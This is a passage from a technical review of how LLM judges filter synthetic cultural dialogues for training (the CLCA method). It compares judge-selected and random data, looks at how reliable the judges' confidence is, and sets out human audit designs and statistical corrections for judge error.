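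CLCA's two criteria don't protect variety in this way, because it discards a dialogue that gets a confident "bad" on either one. Adding the second criterion can therefore only narrow the range of dialogues that are kept, whereas Falahati and colleagues' method can keep an output that satisfies either criterion. Alternating between judges with different ideas of a culture would be closer to their method, which worked.

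The judge's preferences may also change if the developer retrains it along with the generator. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a similar loop, in which people's preferences change in response to the model. It identifies drifting preferences as a risk in addition to the loss of variety, and again finds that real data has a stabilising effect.

A developer can also filter for variety directly. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own text for six rounds. Filtering the text by the probability a model assigned to it did not significantly increase variety. A filter based on entropy (a measure of how unpredictable a text is), estimated from the text alone, increased the number of distinct three-word sequences by 42% and reduced repetition by 19%. Such a filter could run alongside a judge, but it would not guarantee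 varied behaviour, because a model can express the same stereotype in many different ways.

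## Do models trained on the filtered dialogues improve?

Models trained on filtered dialogues usually improve, but often only slightly. In CLCA, a model trained on filtered dialogues matched human survey answers better than one trained on unfiltered dialogues. In other experiments, models trained on data selected by a judge mostly did better than models trained on the same amount of randomly selected data. There is much less evidence on whether using the judge's stated confidence helps.

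### CLCA's survey test

Liu and colleagues tested their models on 44 questions about social values, norms and stereotypes from the World Values Survey. For each of the five countries, they picked 1,000 real respondents at random and gave the model each person's details, such as age, region, education and profession. The model then answered the questions as that person, for a total of 220,000 answers per model.

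Accuracy is the share of answers that match what the respondent actually said. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the model's answers for a whole country with the human answers. For one question,

KL divergence = sum over all answers of (model's share) × ln(model's share ÷ human share)

A divergence of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and higher values are worse. If 70% of people agree with a statement and 30% disagree, a model that agrees half the time has a divergence of about 0.09, and one that agrees 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.12. Liu and colleagues average the divergence over the questions.

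They use both measures because a model can match a country's overall distribution of answers while mispredicting individual respondents. If half of Mexican respondents agree with a statement, a model could match that share exactly and still predict every respondent's answer incorrectly.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training data | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before CLCA) | 31.6% | 0.601 |
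| Unfiltered dialogues | 36.1% | 0.564 |
| Filtered dialogues | 39.7% | 0.511 |
| Filtered dialogues without intention labels | 34.5% | 0.570 |
| Filtered dialogues written by Qwen2.5 32B | 34.9% | 0.562 |

Training on unfiltered dialogues raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and filtering them added another 3.7, about 45% of the total gain. Filtering also accounted for about 59% of the total fall in divergence.

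Liu and colleagues report one score per model and don't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs, but their other experiments allow a rough estimate of the noise. They trained the same model on five sets of conversations about mathematics or cultural facts, with little or no social content. Accuracy across the five ranged from 31.5% to 32.9%, and divergence from 0.582 to 0.613. The effect of filtering is larger than either range, so it is probably not just chance.

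After CLCA training, the model still got only about 40% of answers right. Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, got 44.1% right without that training.

### Other explanations for the gain

Liu and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered data only on Llama 3.1 8B, which gained more from CLCA than any other model they tested. CLCA reduced its divergence by 0.090 in total. The largest reduction among the other six models was 0.043, and Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse. Filtering alone helped Llama 3.1 8B more than all of CLCA helped any other model, so filtering probably has a smaller effect on the others.

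Liu and colleagues also didn't compare the filtered set with a random subset of the same size. They don't say how many dialogues the unfiltered set contained. If it contained everything they generated, it was about four times as large as the filtered set, and the model trained on it ran for about four times as many steps. The filter also raised the share of British dialogues and lowered the share of Japanese ones.

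Training a model on 509 randomly chosen dialogues would separate these effects. If it did as well as the model trained on filtered dialogues, the judge's choices would have added nothing. This seems unlikely, because cutting a dataset at random rarely improves a model, but the test would have been easy to run.

The comparison also tests the filter only as a whole, so the entire gain could come from removing repetitive text rather than from cultural judgement. Liu and colleagues did not test a filter that removes every dialogue labelled bad regardless of the judge's stated confidence.

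The filter may have helped partly through the intention labels, which a model adds to the dialogues that pass it. Filtered dialogues without these labels gave an accuracy of 34.5%, lower than unfiltered dialogues, which presumably had them. The labels alone did not help, giving an accuracy of 31.2%. Sensible conversations may be easier to label correctly, in which case a good filter would improve both the dialogues and the labels.

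The choice of generator mattered about as much as the filter. The model trained on filtered dialogues from Qwen2.5 32B was no better than the one trained on Llama's unfiltered dialogues. The Qwen set was also smaller, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from writing quality.

### What survey answers can and can't measure

The survey is an indirect test of what the dialogues teach. CLCA trains a model on everyday conversations, such as the one in the shopping mall, then tests it by asking it to pick a survey option by number. This score doesn't penalize a model for learning to repeat itself or lose track of the setting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers are only a proxy for people's values, and they didn't test whether the trained models hold better conversations.

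When a model refuses to answer, both measures count the refusal as wrong, and the divergence calculation treats it as an extra answer that no human gave. Without a correction, this would make the divergence infinite, so the calculation must include some small correction, which the paper doesn't describe. If the correction set the human share to 0.1%, refusing 5% of the time would add about 0.2 to a model's divergence. That is nearly four times the effect of the filter, so even a small change in refusals could change the divergence substantially.

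Accuracy is much less sensitive to the refusal rate. If the model is right on about 40% of the questions it answers, it would have to refuse about nine fewer questions per 100 for that alone to raise accuracy by 3.7 points. The paper doesn't report refusal rates, but the gain in accuracy is the more reliable of the two results.

The training data are also not fully independent of the test. The cultural profiles that guided the generator come partly from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales derived from World Values Survey answers. The description "uttermost secular" in Japan's profile, for example, summarises the kind of data on which the trained model is later tested. If the judge favoured dialogues close to these profiles, filtering could raise the survey score while making the dialogues more stereotyped.

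The results for individual countries also suggest that a large gain on the survey doesn't require data that local readers find convincing. Germany's divergence fell by 0.178 with CLCA, more than twice as much as any other country's. Yet Germany had only 85 dialogues, the second-smallest number, and German raters rejected more of the intention labels than raters from any other country. Five countries are too few to establish a pattern.

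Two of the CLCA researchers later worked on *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which questions whether training on World Values Survey data captures cultural nuance or helps with other tasks, such as classifying offensive language. The team found that relying on survey data alone can have a homogenising effect. CLCA trains on dialogues instead, but it uses only the survey to measure success.

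### Judge-selected data against random data

Researchers have used prompted judges to filter training data since at least 2024. In AlpaGasus, a method from that year, a language model scores each training example directly. *Diversity as a Reward* (2025) includes AlpaGasus as a baseline. More recent experiments include a control that CLCA lacks, a random subset of the same size.

*Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (Mehri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write 10,000 instructions with responses and then refine each response. The filter kept the roughly 5,000 pairs in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the refined response to the original. Mehri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on subsets of different sizes and measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to its own, with a correction for length.

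Judge-selected subsets did better than random ones. Training on 4,000 selected examples raised the win rate from 22.9% to 42.6%, and training on all 10,000 raised it to 44.0%. The standard error was about 1.7 points, so the two did about equally well. The filter therefore saved training time but didn't produce a better model, whereas in CLCA the filtered data did better than the unfiltered data. One reason may be that the judge discarded responses it didn't prefer to an earlier draft, and these weren't necessarily bad.

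*OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) has a cleaner comparison because it tests the trained models by running their code, without a judge. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 500,000 random programming examples and another on 500,000 that a judge had given the top score of 5. The second model solved 84.8% of HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, compared with 82.9% for the first, a difference of three problems. On the three other tests, the second model scored between 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points higher.

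These gains are small but consistent. The data left little room for improvement because the randomly selected examples already averaged 4.42 out of 5. A filter can help more when the generator writes many bad examples, as may have happened in CLCA. The judge also did better than a filter that ran tests on each example's code. That filter barely beat random selection. *OpenCodeInstruct* suggests that the judge did better because it assesses the question and the solution together and doesn't depend on whether the code runs.

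Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared training data selected by a large judge, by a small probe and at random. Llama 3 8B wrote solutions to mathematics and science problems. The large judge, DeepSeek-V3, graded the solutions on five qualities, including logic and factual accuracy. The probe used the internal activations of Qwen3 1.7B, a much smaller model, to predict whether each grade would be high or low. Li and colleagues ranked the solutions by each method and trained the older Llama 2 7B on the best 10%, then the best 20%, and so on.

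Both filters usually did better than random selection, and the probe did about as well as the large judge. Since the probe had learned to predict DeepSeek-V3's grades, this shows that a model that uses little compute can reproduce a judge's choices, but it isn't independent evidence that those choices were right.

Random selection sometimes beat the filters in the middle of the size range, which Li and colleagues attribute to lucky samples. Luck could equally have helped the filters at other sizes, so several random draws at each size would make the comparison more convincing.

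The student's results also tended to rise, fall and then rise again as Li and colleagues added lower-ranked solutions. The researchers suggest that quality matters most when there is little data, and that quantity makes up for poor quality as the dataset grows. If the same is true of dialogues, a filter could help a developer with a few hundred of them more than one with a million.

### When random selection does as well

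Other ways of selecting data often fail to beat random selection. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested methods that score training examples without an outside model, using two datasets with millions of examples. Nearly all struggled to do significantly better than random selection. The paper concludes that variety matters more than quality alone, and that filtering by length gave steady improvements.

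*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) similarly reports that random selection often did better than five methods that select examples by difficulty. Models trained on half the data, even a random half, were nearly as good as models trained on all of it, so the datasets evidently contained a lot of redundancy. A filter that discards half of such a dataset can appear effective even though almost any half would have worked.

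These two papers didn't test judges that grade examples against written criteria, so they don't contradict the results for judge-selected data. They do show why judge-selected data should be compared with randomly selected data as well as with the full dataset. Random selection is a strong baseline because it preserves the variety of the original data, which a judge may reduce.

Whether selecting by quality beats random selection can depend on how much data is kept. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024), the 1,000 highest-quality examples from the Dolly dataset trained a worse model than 1,000 random ones, but the best 3,000 trained a better model than 3,000 random ones. CLCA kept only 509 dialogues, so its selection might not beat 509 random dialogues.

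Choosing the longest responses beat random selection in every comparison in that paper, and also beat selection by quality or variety. CLCA's judge is therefore worth comparing with a rule that keeps the longest dialogues. If the rule did as well, a developer could do without the judge.

### Removing only the confidence threshold

SynUC, the method for detecting users' conflicting requests, provides the most direct test of stated confidence. Its verifier states its confidence in an example's label, such as "implicit conflict", whereas CLCA's judge states its confidence that a dialogue is bad. In SynUC, low confidence suggests that a label may be wrong, which is a serious fault in training data for a classifier. Dialogues that a model is trained to imitate have no such labels, so SynUC's results may not apply to CLCA.

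When Wang and colleagues removed only the confidence threshold, the clearest effect was a drop of five percentage points in the share of implicit conflicts the model caught after the first stage of training. The test set has 127 such conflicts, so the difference is about six cases. The margin of error for the full method was 2.3 points over five runs, so the threshold probably helped at that stage. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded the model for correct labels and may have made up most of the loss.

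Removing the threshold also added 317 examples to the training set. The larger set did worse after the first stage, so the threshold's benefit can't come from having more data. Still, Wang and colleagues didn't try removing 317 examples at random.

It would also help to know how many of the 317 labels were wrong. Two people checked 100 of the kept examples and agreed with 93% and 95% of the labels, but they didn't check any of the discarded ones. If the discarded labels were right just as often, the verifier's confidence would not have helped separate right labels from wrong ones, and the threshold would only have shrunk the dataset.

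Humans labelled the test examples, so the judge had no part in scoring the trained model. This makes the result more trustworthy than a score from the judge would be.

### When the judge that filters also gives the final score

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which supplied many of CLCA's scenarios, used GPT-4 both to select training conversations and to rate the trained model. The project trained Mistral 7B to pursue social goals in conversation, such as persuading a friend to join a trip. GPT-4 rated how well each speaker achieved their goal, from 0 to 10, and Mistral trained on the highly rated conversations. It learned first from conversations between two copies of GPT-4 and then from its own. People also rated the trained model.

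The table gives the average scores on the 14 hardest tasks.

| Model | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral 7B | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

The small model trailed GPT-4 by only 0.18 points in GPT-4's ratings, but by 0.96 points in human ratings. GPT-4 rated both models higher than people did, but the difference between its ratings and people's was more than twice as large for the small model, and had grown as that model was trained.

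The training did work. People also found that the model was better at achieving its goals, more believable, and better at following social rules. But GPT-4 overestimated the improvement, even though Wang and colleagues had chosen goal achievement because earlier work found that GPT-4 agreed with people more closely on it than on other social skills.

Some of the exaggeration could be preference leakage, because Mistral had trained on conversations that GPT-4 wrote. But GPT-4 also overrated models that had trained only on their own conversations, which GPT-4 had selected but not written. This suggests that selection alone can train a model to produce what the judge rates highly.

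Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a dialogue's true quality and the judge's own taste, and that the two are unrelated, normally distributed and equally variable. If dialogues are chosen for their high scores, half of their advantage then comes from quality and half from taste, on average. Dialogues that score 2 points above average would be only 1 point better in quality.

A model that imitates the filtered dialogues perfectly will acquire both their higher quality and their fit to the judge's preferences. If each is worth 1 point, the judge that chose the dialogues would report an improvement of 2 points, while people would see an improvement of 1. A judge with unrelated preferences would also report 1 point on average. A judge that shared half of the first judge's preferences would report 1.5, so switching to a related model would remove only part of the overstatement.

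Under these assumptions, the share of the improvement that is real equals the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. The correlation here is about 0.71, so half of the improvement is real. The best judge in the *MEDAL* test had a correlation of 0.45 with human scores, so only about a fifth would be real. Human scores are noisy too, so the real share would probably be higher, but most of the apparent gain could still reflect the judge's taste.

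Using the same judge twice also hides the faults it can't detect. A judge that misses replies lacking empathy when it filters will miss them again in the final test, so the developer may see an excellent score and have no reason to suspect a problem.

Mehri and colleagues' experiment has a milder form of this risk, because GPT-4o-mini selected the data and GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, scored the results. The random subsets control for part of it, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples in every subset and a general bias toward its style would raise all the scores. But if the two models share a bias toward certain responses, the selected subsets would still have an unfair advantage.

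Checking the final judge against human labels helps. In *DKL*, Llama 3.1 70B filtered the test questions, and the closely related Llama 3.3 70B scored the trained models' answers. People also labelled some of the answers to measure how often Llama 3.3 was right. They labelled only answers to questions that had passed the filter, which is reasonable because the test contained only those questions. But if the filter had removed questions that confuse Llama models, the test would be easier for those models, and this check would not reveal it.

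## How can a filter be tested and made more reliable?

The most direct way to test a filter is to have people from each culture label a random sample of the dialogues it kept and another of those it discarded. Without these labels, a developer can't tell whether a new judge, prompt or threshold has improved the filter.

### Auditing both piles

An audit has five steps:

1. Save every dialogue, including the discarded ones, with the judge's verdicts and confidence.
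2. For each culture, draw one random sample from the kept pile and one from the discarded pile.
3. Mix the two samples and give them to several readers from that culture, who work separately and don't know which pile a dialogue came from.
4. Ask each reader for one label on quality and another on cultural fit, and decide in advance how to combine the readers' labels.
5. Scale each sample's results up to the size of its pile, then calculate the catch rate and the loss rate with their margins of error.

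In a hypothetical example, a filter keeps 500 of 2,000 dialogues, about the same share as in CLCA. Readers then label 100 of the kept dialogues and 100 of the rejected ones.

| Pile | Good in sample | Bad in sample | Pile size | Estimated good | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 85 | 15 | 500 | 425 | 75 |
| Discarded | 40 | 60 | 1,500 | 600 | 900 |
| Total | | | 2,000 | 1,025 | 975 |

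The catch rate is 900 ÷ 975, or 92%, and the loss rate is 600 ÷ 1,025, or 59%. Without scaling, the 200 labels would give a catch rate of 80% and a loss rate of 32%, because the sample contains too few discarded dialogues.

The margin of error is easiest to find from the odds. The filter discards 900 bad dialogues and keeps 75, so the odds of catching a bad one are 12 to 1. The standard error of the natural logarithm of these odds is

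√(0.40 ÷ 60 + 0.85 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.25

where each term is the share of good dialogues in one sample divided by its number of bad ones. Multiplying and dividing the odds by *e* to the power 1.96 × 0.25, or about 1.64, gives a 95% interval of 7.3 to 19.7. That corresponds to a catch rate between 88% and 95%. The same calculation with good and bad exchanged puts the loss rate between 52% and 65%.

Labelling only the kept dialogues would give the purity, 85%, but not the loss rate. If 5% of the discarded dialogues were good, the filter would have lost 75 of 500 good dialogues, or 15%. If 80% were good, it would have lost 1,200 of 1,625, or 74%. The purity would be 85% in both cases. CLCA's human check has this limitation.

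The audit can also test the judge's confidence words. Suppose the judge was "very confident" about 40 of the 100 discarded dialogues in the sample, and 36 of those judgments were correct. It was "confident" about the other 60, and 24 of those were correct. If the filter discarded only the "very confident" cases, the loss rate would fall to 6% and the catch rate to 55%. The filter would keep 1,400 dialogues instead of 500, but their purity would drop to 69%.

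Readers would label 100 dialogues from each pile for each of five cultures, or 1,000 in total. With five readers per dialogue at a minute each, this would take about 83 hours, which is feasible for most research projects. CLCA kept only 69 Japanese dialogues, so readers could label all of them.

### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

Developers sometimes check a judge against a second judge instead of against people. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) presents a method for training AI agents to give each helper access only to the files and tools it needs. The judge, GLM-5.2, graded 4,413 records of agents at work, and the developers trained on the 2,871 that passed. They then had GPT-6 Sol grade 100 records drawn at random before filtering, and the two judges agreed on 91% of them.

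The two judges agreed on 91 of the 100 records, which is strong agreement. If both passed 65% of the records, they would agree on about 55% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.80. But no person labelled the records, so errors that both judges made on the same record would go undetected. The nine disagreements show only that the judges made at least nine errors between them. Their average accuracy would be 95.5% if both were right whenever they agreed, but 75.5% if both were wrong on 20 of those 91 records.

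Shared errors on that scale are plausible. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they tended to err in the same direction, reporting contradictions that most people didn't see. GLM-5.2 is the default model in *From Procedures to Permissions*, so it probably wrote the records it graded. Adding a second judge can't rule out the possibility that both models rate the same faulty style too highly.

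As the paper says, the comparison tests how much the choice of judge matters. The paper's better evidence for the filter is that models trained on randomly selected records did worse than models trained on filtered ones.

High agreement with people can also be misleading. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with the correct labels 91% of the time can overstate or understate the share of good outputs by up to nine percentage points. They also prove that agreement can be high when the verdicts contain no information, a problem that kappa corrects for.

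### Comparing the judge with people fairly

An audit with several readers per dialogue can also compare the judge with a typical reader, but it has to measure both in the same way. The usual method compares the judge with the readers' combined label, but compares each reader with the other readers individually. This favours the judge, because a combined label varies less than one reader's label.

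*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* gives an example in which nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. Mistral Large's agreement with the students' median rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.28, while the students' agreement with one another was 0.23. The judge therefore appeared to do better than the students, but when the researchers compared each student with the median of the other eight, agreement was 0.40. The difference between 0.28 and 0.40 wasn't statistically significant.

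Testing a judge only on items that human raters dispute also gives it a false lead over those raters. On code summaries that divided the human raters, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the combined label far better than the raters agreed with one another. The researchers then replaced the judge with one of the human raters and used the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. The human rater's lead was about as large. Raters whose disagreement marks an item as disputed will naturally show low agreement on it, so any rater not used to select the items will look better by comparison.

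The newer judges Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the combined ratings more closely than the older judges did in at most four of nine comparisons. Two systems that each combine several agents matched the human baseline on code readability, but not consistently on the other tasks.

This is a reason for a dialogue audit to use five readers per dialogue instead of two or three. The developer can then compare each reader, and the judge, with the median of the other four readers.

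### Using another judge or a panel

The simplest change is to use a judge unrelated to the generator. It costs no more per dialogue, and earlier results on reviewers suggest that it will catch more errors than a generator checking its own work. A panel requires one call per judge and helps only to the extent that its members make different errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found little benefit from panels of judges. It took the median of three or four judges' scores on seven sets of ratings, including one of single dialogue turns. The median did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of the seven. The three-model panel also repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by Jev, the commercial labelling model, even though Jev works differently from a language model.

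This comparison slightly understates the value of panels, because the best single judge was chosen using the same data. A developer without human labels might choose the worst judge, and a panel offers some protection against that. In *SynthAVE*, the judges did better together than any of them did alone. But for a developer with 200 labelled dialogues, finding a good single judge is probably better value than paying for several judges on every dialogue.

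### Asking narrower questions

CLCA's judge could answer several specific questions instead of deciding whether a dialogue is "aligned to the culture". For the argument over a repair bill in Puebla, the questions might be whether the customer uses a suitable form of address, whether a mechanic would respond so bluntly, and whether the details belong to the same place.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that language models agree much more on specific qualities than on overall preference. They had 21 judges compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges preferred different responses overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the single-quality comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 found the same plan more specific. Much of the judges' disagreement therefore seems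 to be about which qualities matter most.

But agreement was far lower on some important qualities, such as factual accuracy (64.2% when the judges preferred different responses). Cultural questions often depend on facts, so splitting them up won't give the judge knowledge it lacks. In *JuICE*, more detailed instructions helped judges find more cultural errors but also caused more false alarms.

A developer who adds sample dialogues to the prompt should include as many bad ones as good ones. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the balance of accepted and rejected examples for a judge that marked answers right or wrong. When most examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose above the human consensus by 29.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 19.5 on another. An equal skew towards rejections had no such effect. A filter whose prompt contains mostly good dialogues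 may therefore let too many bad ones through. Balancing the examples requires no extra judge calls. The paper also recommends averaging over at least four sets of examples, which requires at least four times as many calls.

### Fitting the judge's answers to human ratings

Once people have rated some dialogues, a developer can use the ratings to learn how to combine the judge's answers. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM-RUBRIC* on 250 synthetic conversations about computer problems. Three people from a pool of 24 rated each conversation, which gave 741 usable sets of ratings. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation, on topics such as naturalness, conciseness and sources. A small neural network then learned to use those nine answers to predict each person's overall rating on a scale of 1 to 4.

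GPT-3.5's direct answer to the overall question had a root-mean-square error of 0.86 to 0.98 points, depending on how the researchers read it. Guessing the average every time gave a smaller error, 0.82. Fitting the human ratings using only the overall answer barely helped (0.80), but using the answers to all nine questions reduced the error to 0.40. On 223 real conversations, the error was 0.42.

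These errors make the method look better than it would be as a filter. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only 0.40 on the synthetic conversations. If that correlation was calculated across all the ratings together, the error couldn't have been lower than about 0.75. One explanation is that the correlation measures how well the network ranks conversations within each person's ratings, and that much of the drop in error came from learning how generously each person rates. A filter has to tell good dialogues from bad ones, so the modest correlation matters more than the errors.

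GPT-3.5's answers about redundancy had almost no correlation with people's answers (0.03), and leaving that question out made no significant difference to the predictions. This is worrying for CLCA, whose quality prompt relies on spotting repetition. GPT-4 may well do better, but that is worth checking.

A simpler method is to learn one weight per quality. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's answers fixed and fitted the weights to reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. On the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256. Reweighting also beat fine-tuning the judge on 256 labels per dataset for all four judges, but fine-tuning on all the training data did better for three of them. Nobody seems to have tried this on cultural fit, and the weights would probably differ between cultures.

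### Getting more useful confidence

Repeated sampling gave mixed results in Radharapu and colleagues' tests. Changing the prompt between samples seems to work better. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare each pair of chatbot answers five times, each time with five examples of a different person's choices in the prompt. They averaged the probabilities the model gave each option and used the higher average as its confidence.

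| Source of confidence | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the judge | 21.5 | 0.55 |
| Probability of a single verdict | 21.7 | 0.64 |
| Five prompts, examples labelled at random | 11.3 | 0.71 |
| Five prompts, examples labelled by people | 9.5 | 0.72 |

In the third row, examples with random labels worked almost as well as those with real labels, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt and very little from imitating people's preferences. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit without collecting labels from people, but would need five times as many calls.

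In *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had the judge write an argument for each possible verdict, then measured how probable each verdict was after each argument. They counted the judge as certain if one verdict remained likely whatever the argument, and such verdicts were more often correct. A choice between good and bad takes six calls to the model, but a five-point scale takes 30. Both methods need the model's probabilities for its answers, which not every commercial service provides.

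Training can also improve stated confidence. In Cacioli's experiment, it made a small model's confidence much more informative but its answers less accurate. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a model practise instead of training it. The model answers 50 multiple-choice questions, states its confidence each time and receives a score. At 90% confidence, it gains 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187. The prompt for new questions then includes a record of all 50 rounds and an instruction to think step by step.

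Across four models and three sets of questions, this lowered the average ECE from 31 points to 13. Thinking step by step accounted for most of the drop, lowering the ECE to 17 on its own. It also gave a slightly higher AUROC without the practice rounds (0.69) than with them (0.68). The questions were factual and mathematical, so the results may not carry over to judging dialogues. Still, they suggest changing CLCA's prompts to let the judge reason before it answers, which would take almost no effort.

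### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Jung and colleagues also show how to choose a confidence threshold that, with 90% probability, meets a target rate of agreement with people. They start with the highest threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with human labels when its confidence exceeds that threshold, and calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. If that limit is below the disagreement rate the target allows, they lower the threshold and test again. They keep the last threshold that passes before the first failure.

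Guessing a confidence threshold can be very unreliable. In a test on real users' comparisons of chatbots, the target was 85% agreement with human judgments, and the system used 500 human labels. It judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. Trusting any GPT-4 verdict with a confidence of at least 85% met the target in only 0.1% of trials. Choosing the threshold from the observed error rate, without the system's safety margin, met it in 54%.

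The system saved money by asking a small model first and passing on only the pairs on which that model had low confidence. With one prompt per model, it cost about a third less than asking GPT-4 about every pair. With five prompts per model, it cost nearly three times as much and covered only slightly more pairs.

These tests all used comparisons between two answers, but the statistical argument applies equally to labels of good and bad. In the audit example, the judge was wrong about 4 of the 40 "very confident" discards, an observed error rate of 10% with an upper limit of 19%. If the developer wants at least 80% of discards to be correct, "very confident" passes. Adding the "confident" cases raises the observed error rate to 40%, so they fail. CLCA could have used this test to define "high confidence".

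The developer should run this test on "bad" verdicts alone, since only those remove data. The guarantee holds on average across the mix of dialogues that people labelled, so a threshold that works across all five cultures combined could still fail for Japan. Each culture therefore needs its own test. The threshold limits wrongful discards but doesn't ensure that the filter catches many bad dialogues.

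People can then read the doubtful cases. For 900 of the 1,500 discarded dialogues in the example, the judge was only "confident", and about 540 of those 900 are good. If readers identified the good ones correctly, the kept pile would grow to 1,040 dialogues with a purity of 93%. One reader per dialogue may not be enough, though, since Jung and colleagues found that people agreed less on the pairs their system declined to judge (82%) than on those it judged (90%).

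### Correcting an estimate with a few human labels

A developer who changes the generator may want to know what share of the new dialogues is good without repeating the whole audit. The retention rate is a poor guide, because it includes the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical researchers have used since the 1970s. With *K* for the retention rate, and *G*, *C* and *L* for the share of good dialogues, the catch rate and the loss rate as before,

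*G* = (*K* + *C* − 1) ÷ (*C* − *L*)

In the audit example, *K* is 25%, and the formula correctly gives 51% as the share of dialogues that were good. If a new generator raised the retention rate by 10 points to 35%, the estimated share of good dialogues would rise by 30 points to 81%. This assumes that the judge's error rates haven't changed. If the new generator made subtler mistakes, the judge's catch rate would fall and the estimate would be too high.

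The correction fails when *C* and *L* are nearly equal, because it then divides by almost zero. For the Prometheus 2 filter on booking dialogues, no formula could have recovered the share of good dialogues from the judge's verdicts.

Even a decent judge needs a fair number of human labels. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that recognises 90% of correct responses and 70% of incorrect ones. They report that if it passes 30% of responses, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That case is unusually easy because the judge would pass 30% even if every response were wrong, so the estimated share of correct responses is zero and the interval can't extend below it. If the judge passes half the responses, about 900 labels are needed by the same formula.

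*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a related method that allows error rates to vary between groups of outputs, which would suit a judge that is harsher on some cultures. Correcting for a suspected bias without human labels is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length lowered a judge's score for finding the best news summaries from 0.52 to 0.43, because people also preferred the longer ones. CLCA's longer British dialogues might also be better, so a developer should check with readers before penalising length.

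There is a proved limit on how many human labels a judge can save. Dorner and colleagues show that, for an unbiased estimate from a random sample, adding any number of judge verdicts is worth at most multiplying the human labels by

1 ÷ (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the audit example, *r* is 0.39 and the multiple is 1.18, so 100 labels would be worth at most 118. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, *r*² can't exceed 0.5 and the multiple can't exceed 2. In their experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, it passed 2 only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

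Larger savings in human labels are possible when judging is much easier than the task, as it may be for blatant repetition. They are unlikely for cultural fit, where the judge may have no more knowledge than the generator. The audit already achieves much of the available saving by using the judge's verdicts to divide the dialogues into piles of known size. Using the judge's confidence can save a little more. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on exam questions, using the judge's probabilities instead of its plain verdicts consistently reduced the number of human labels needed, but the total reduction was still less than a factor of 2 when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.
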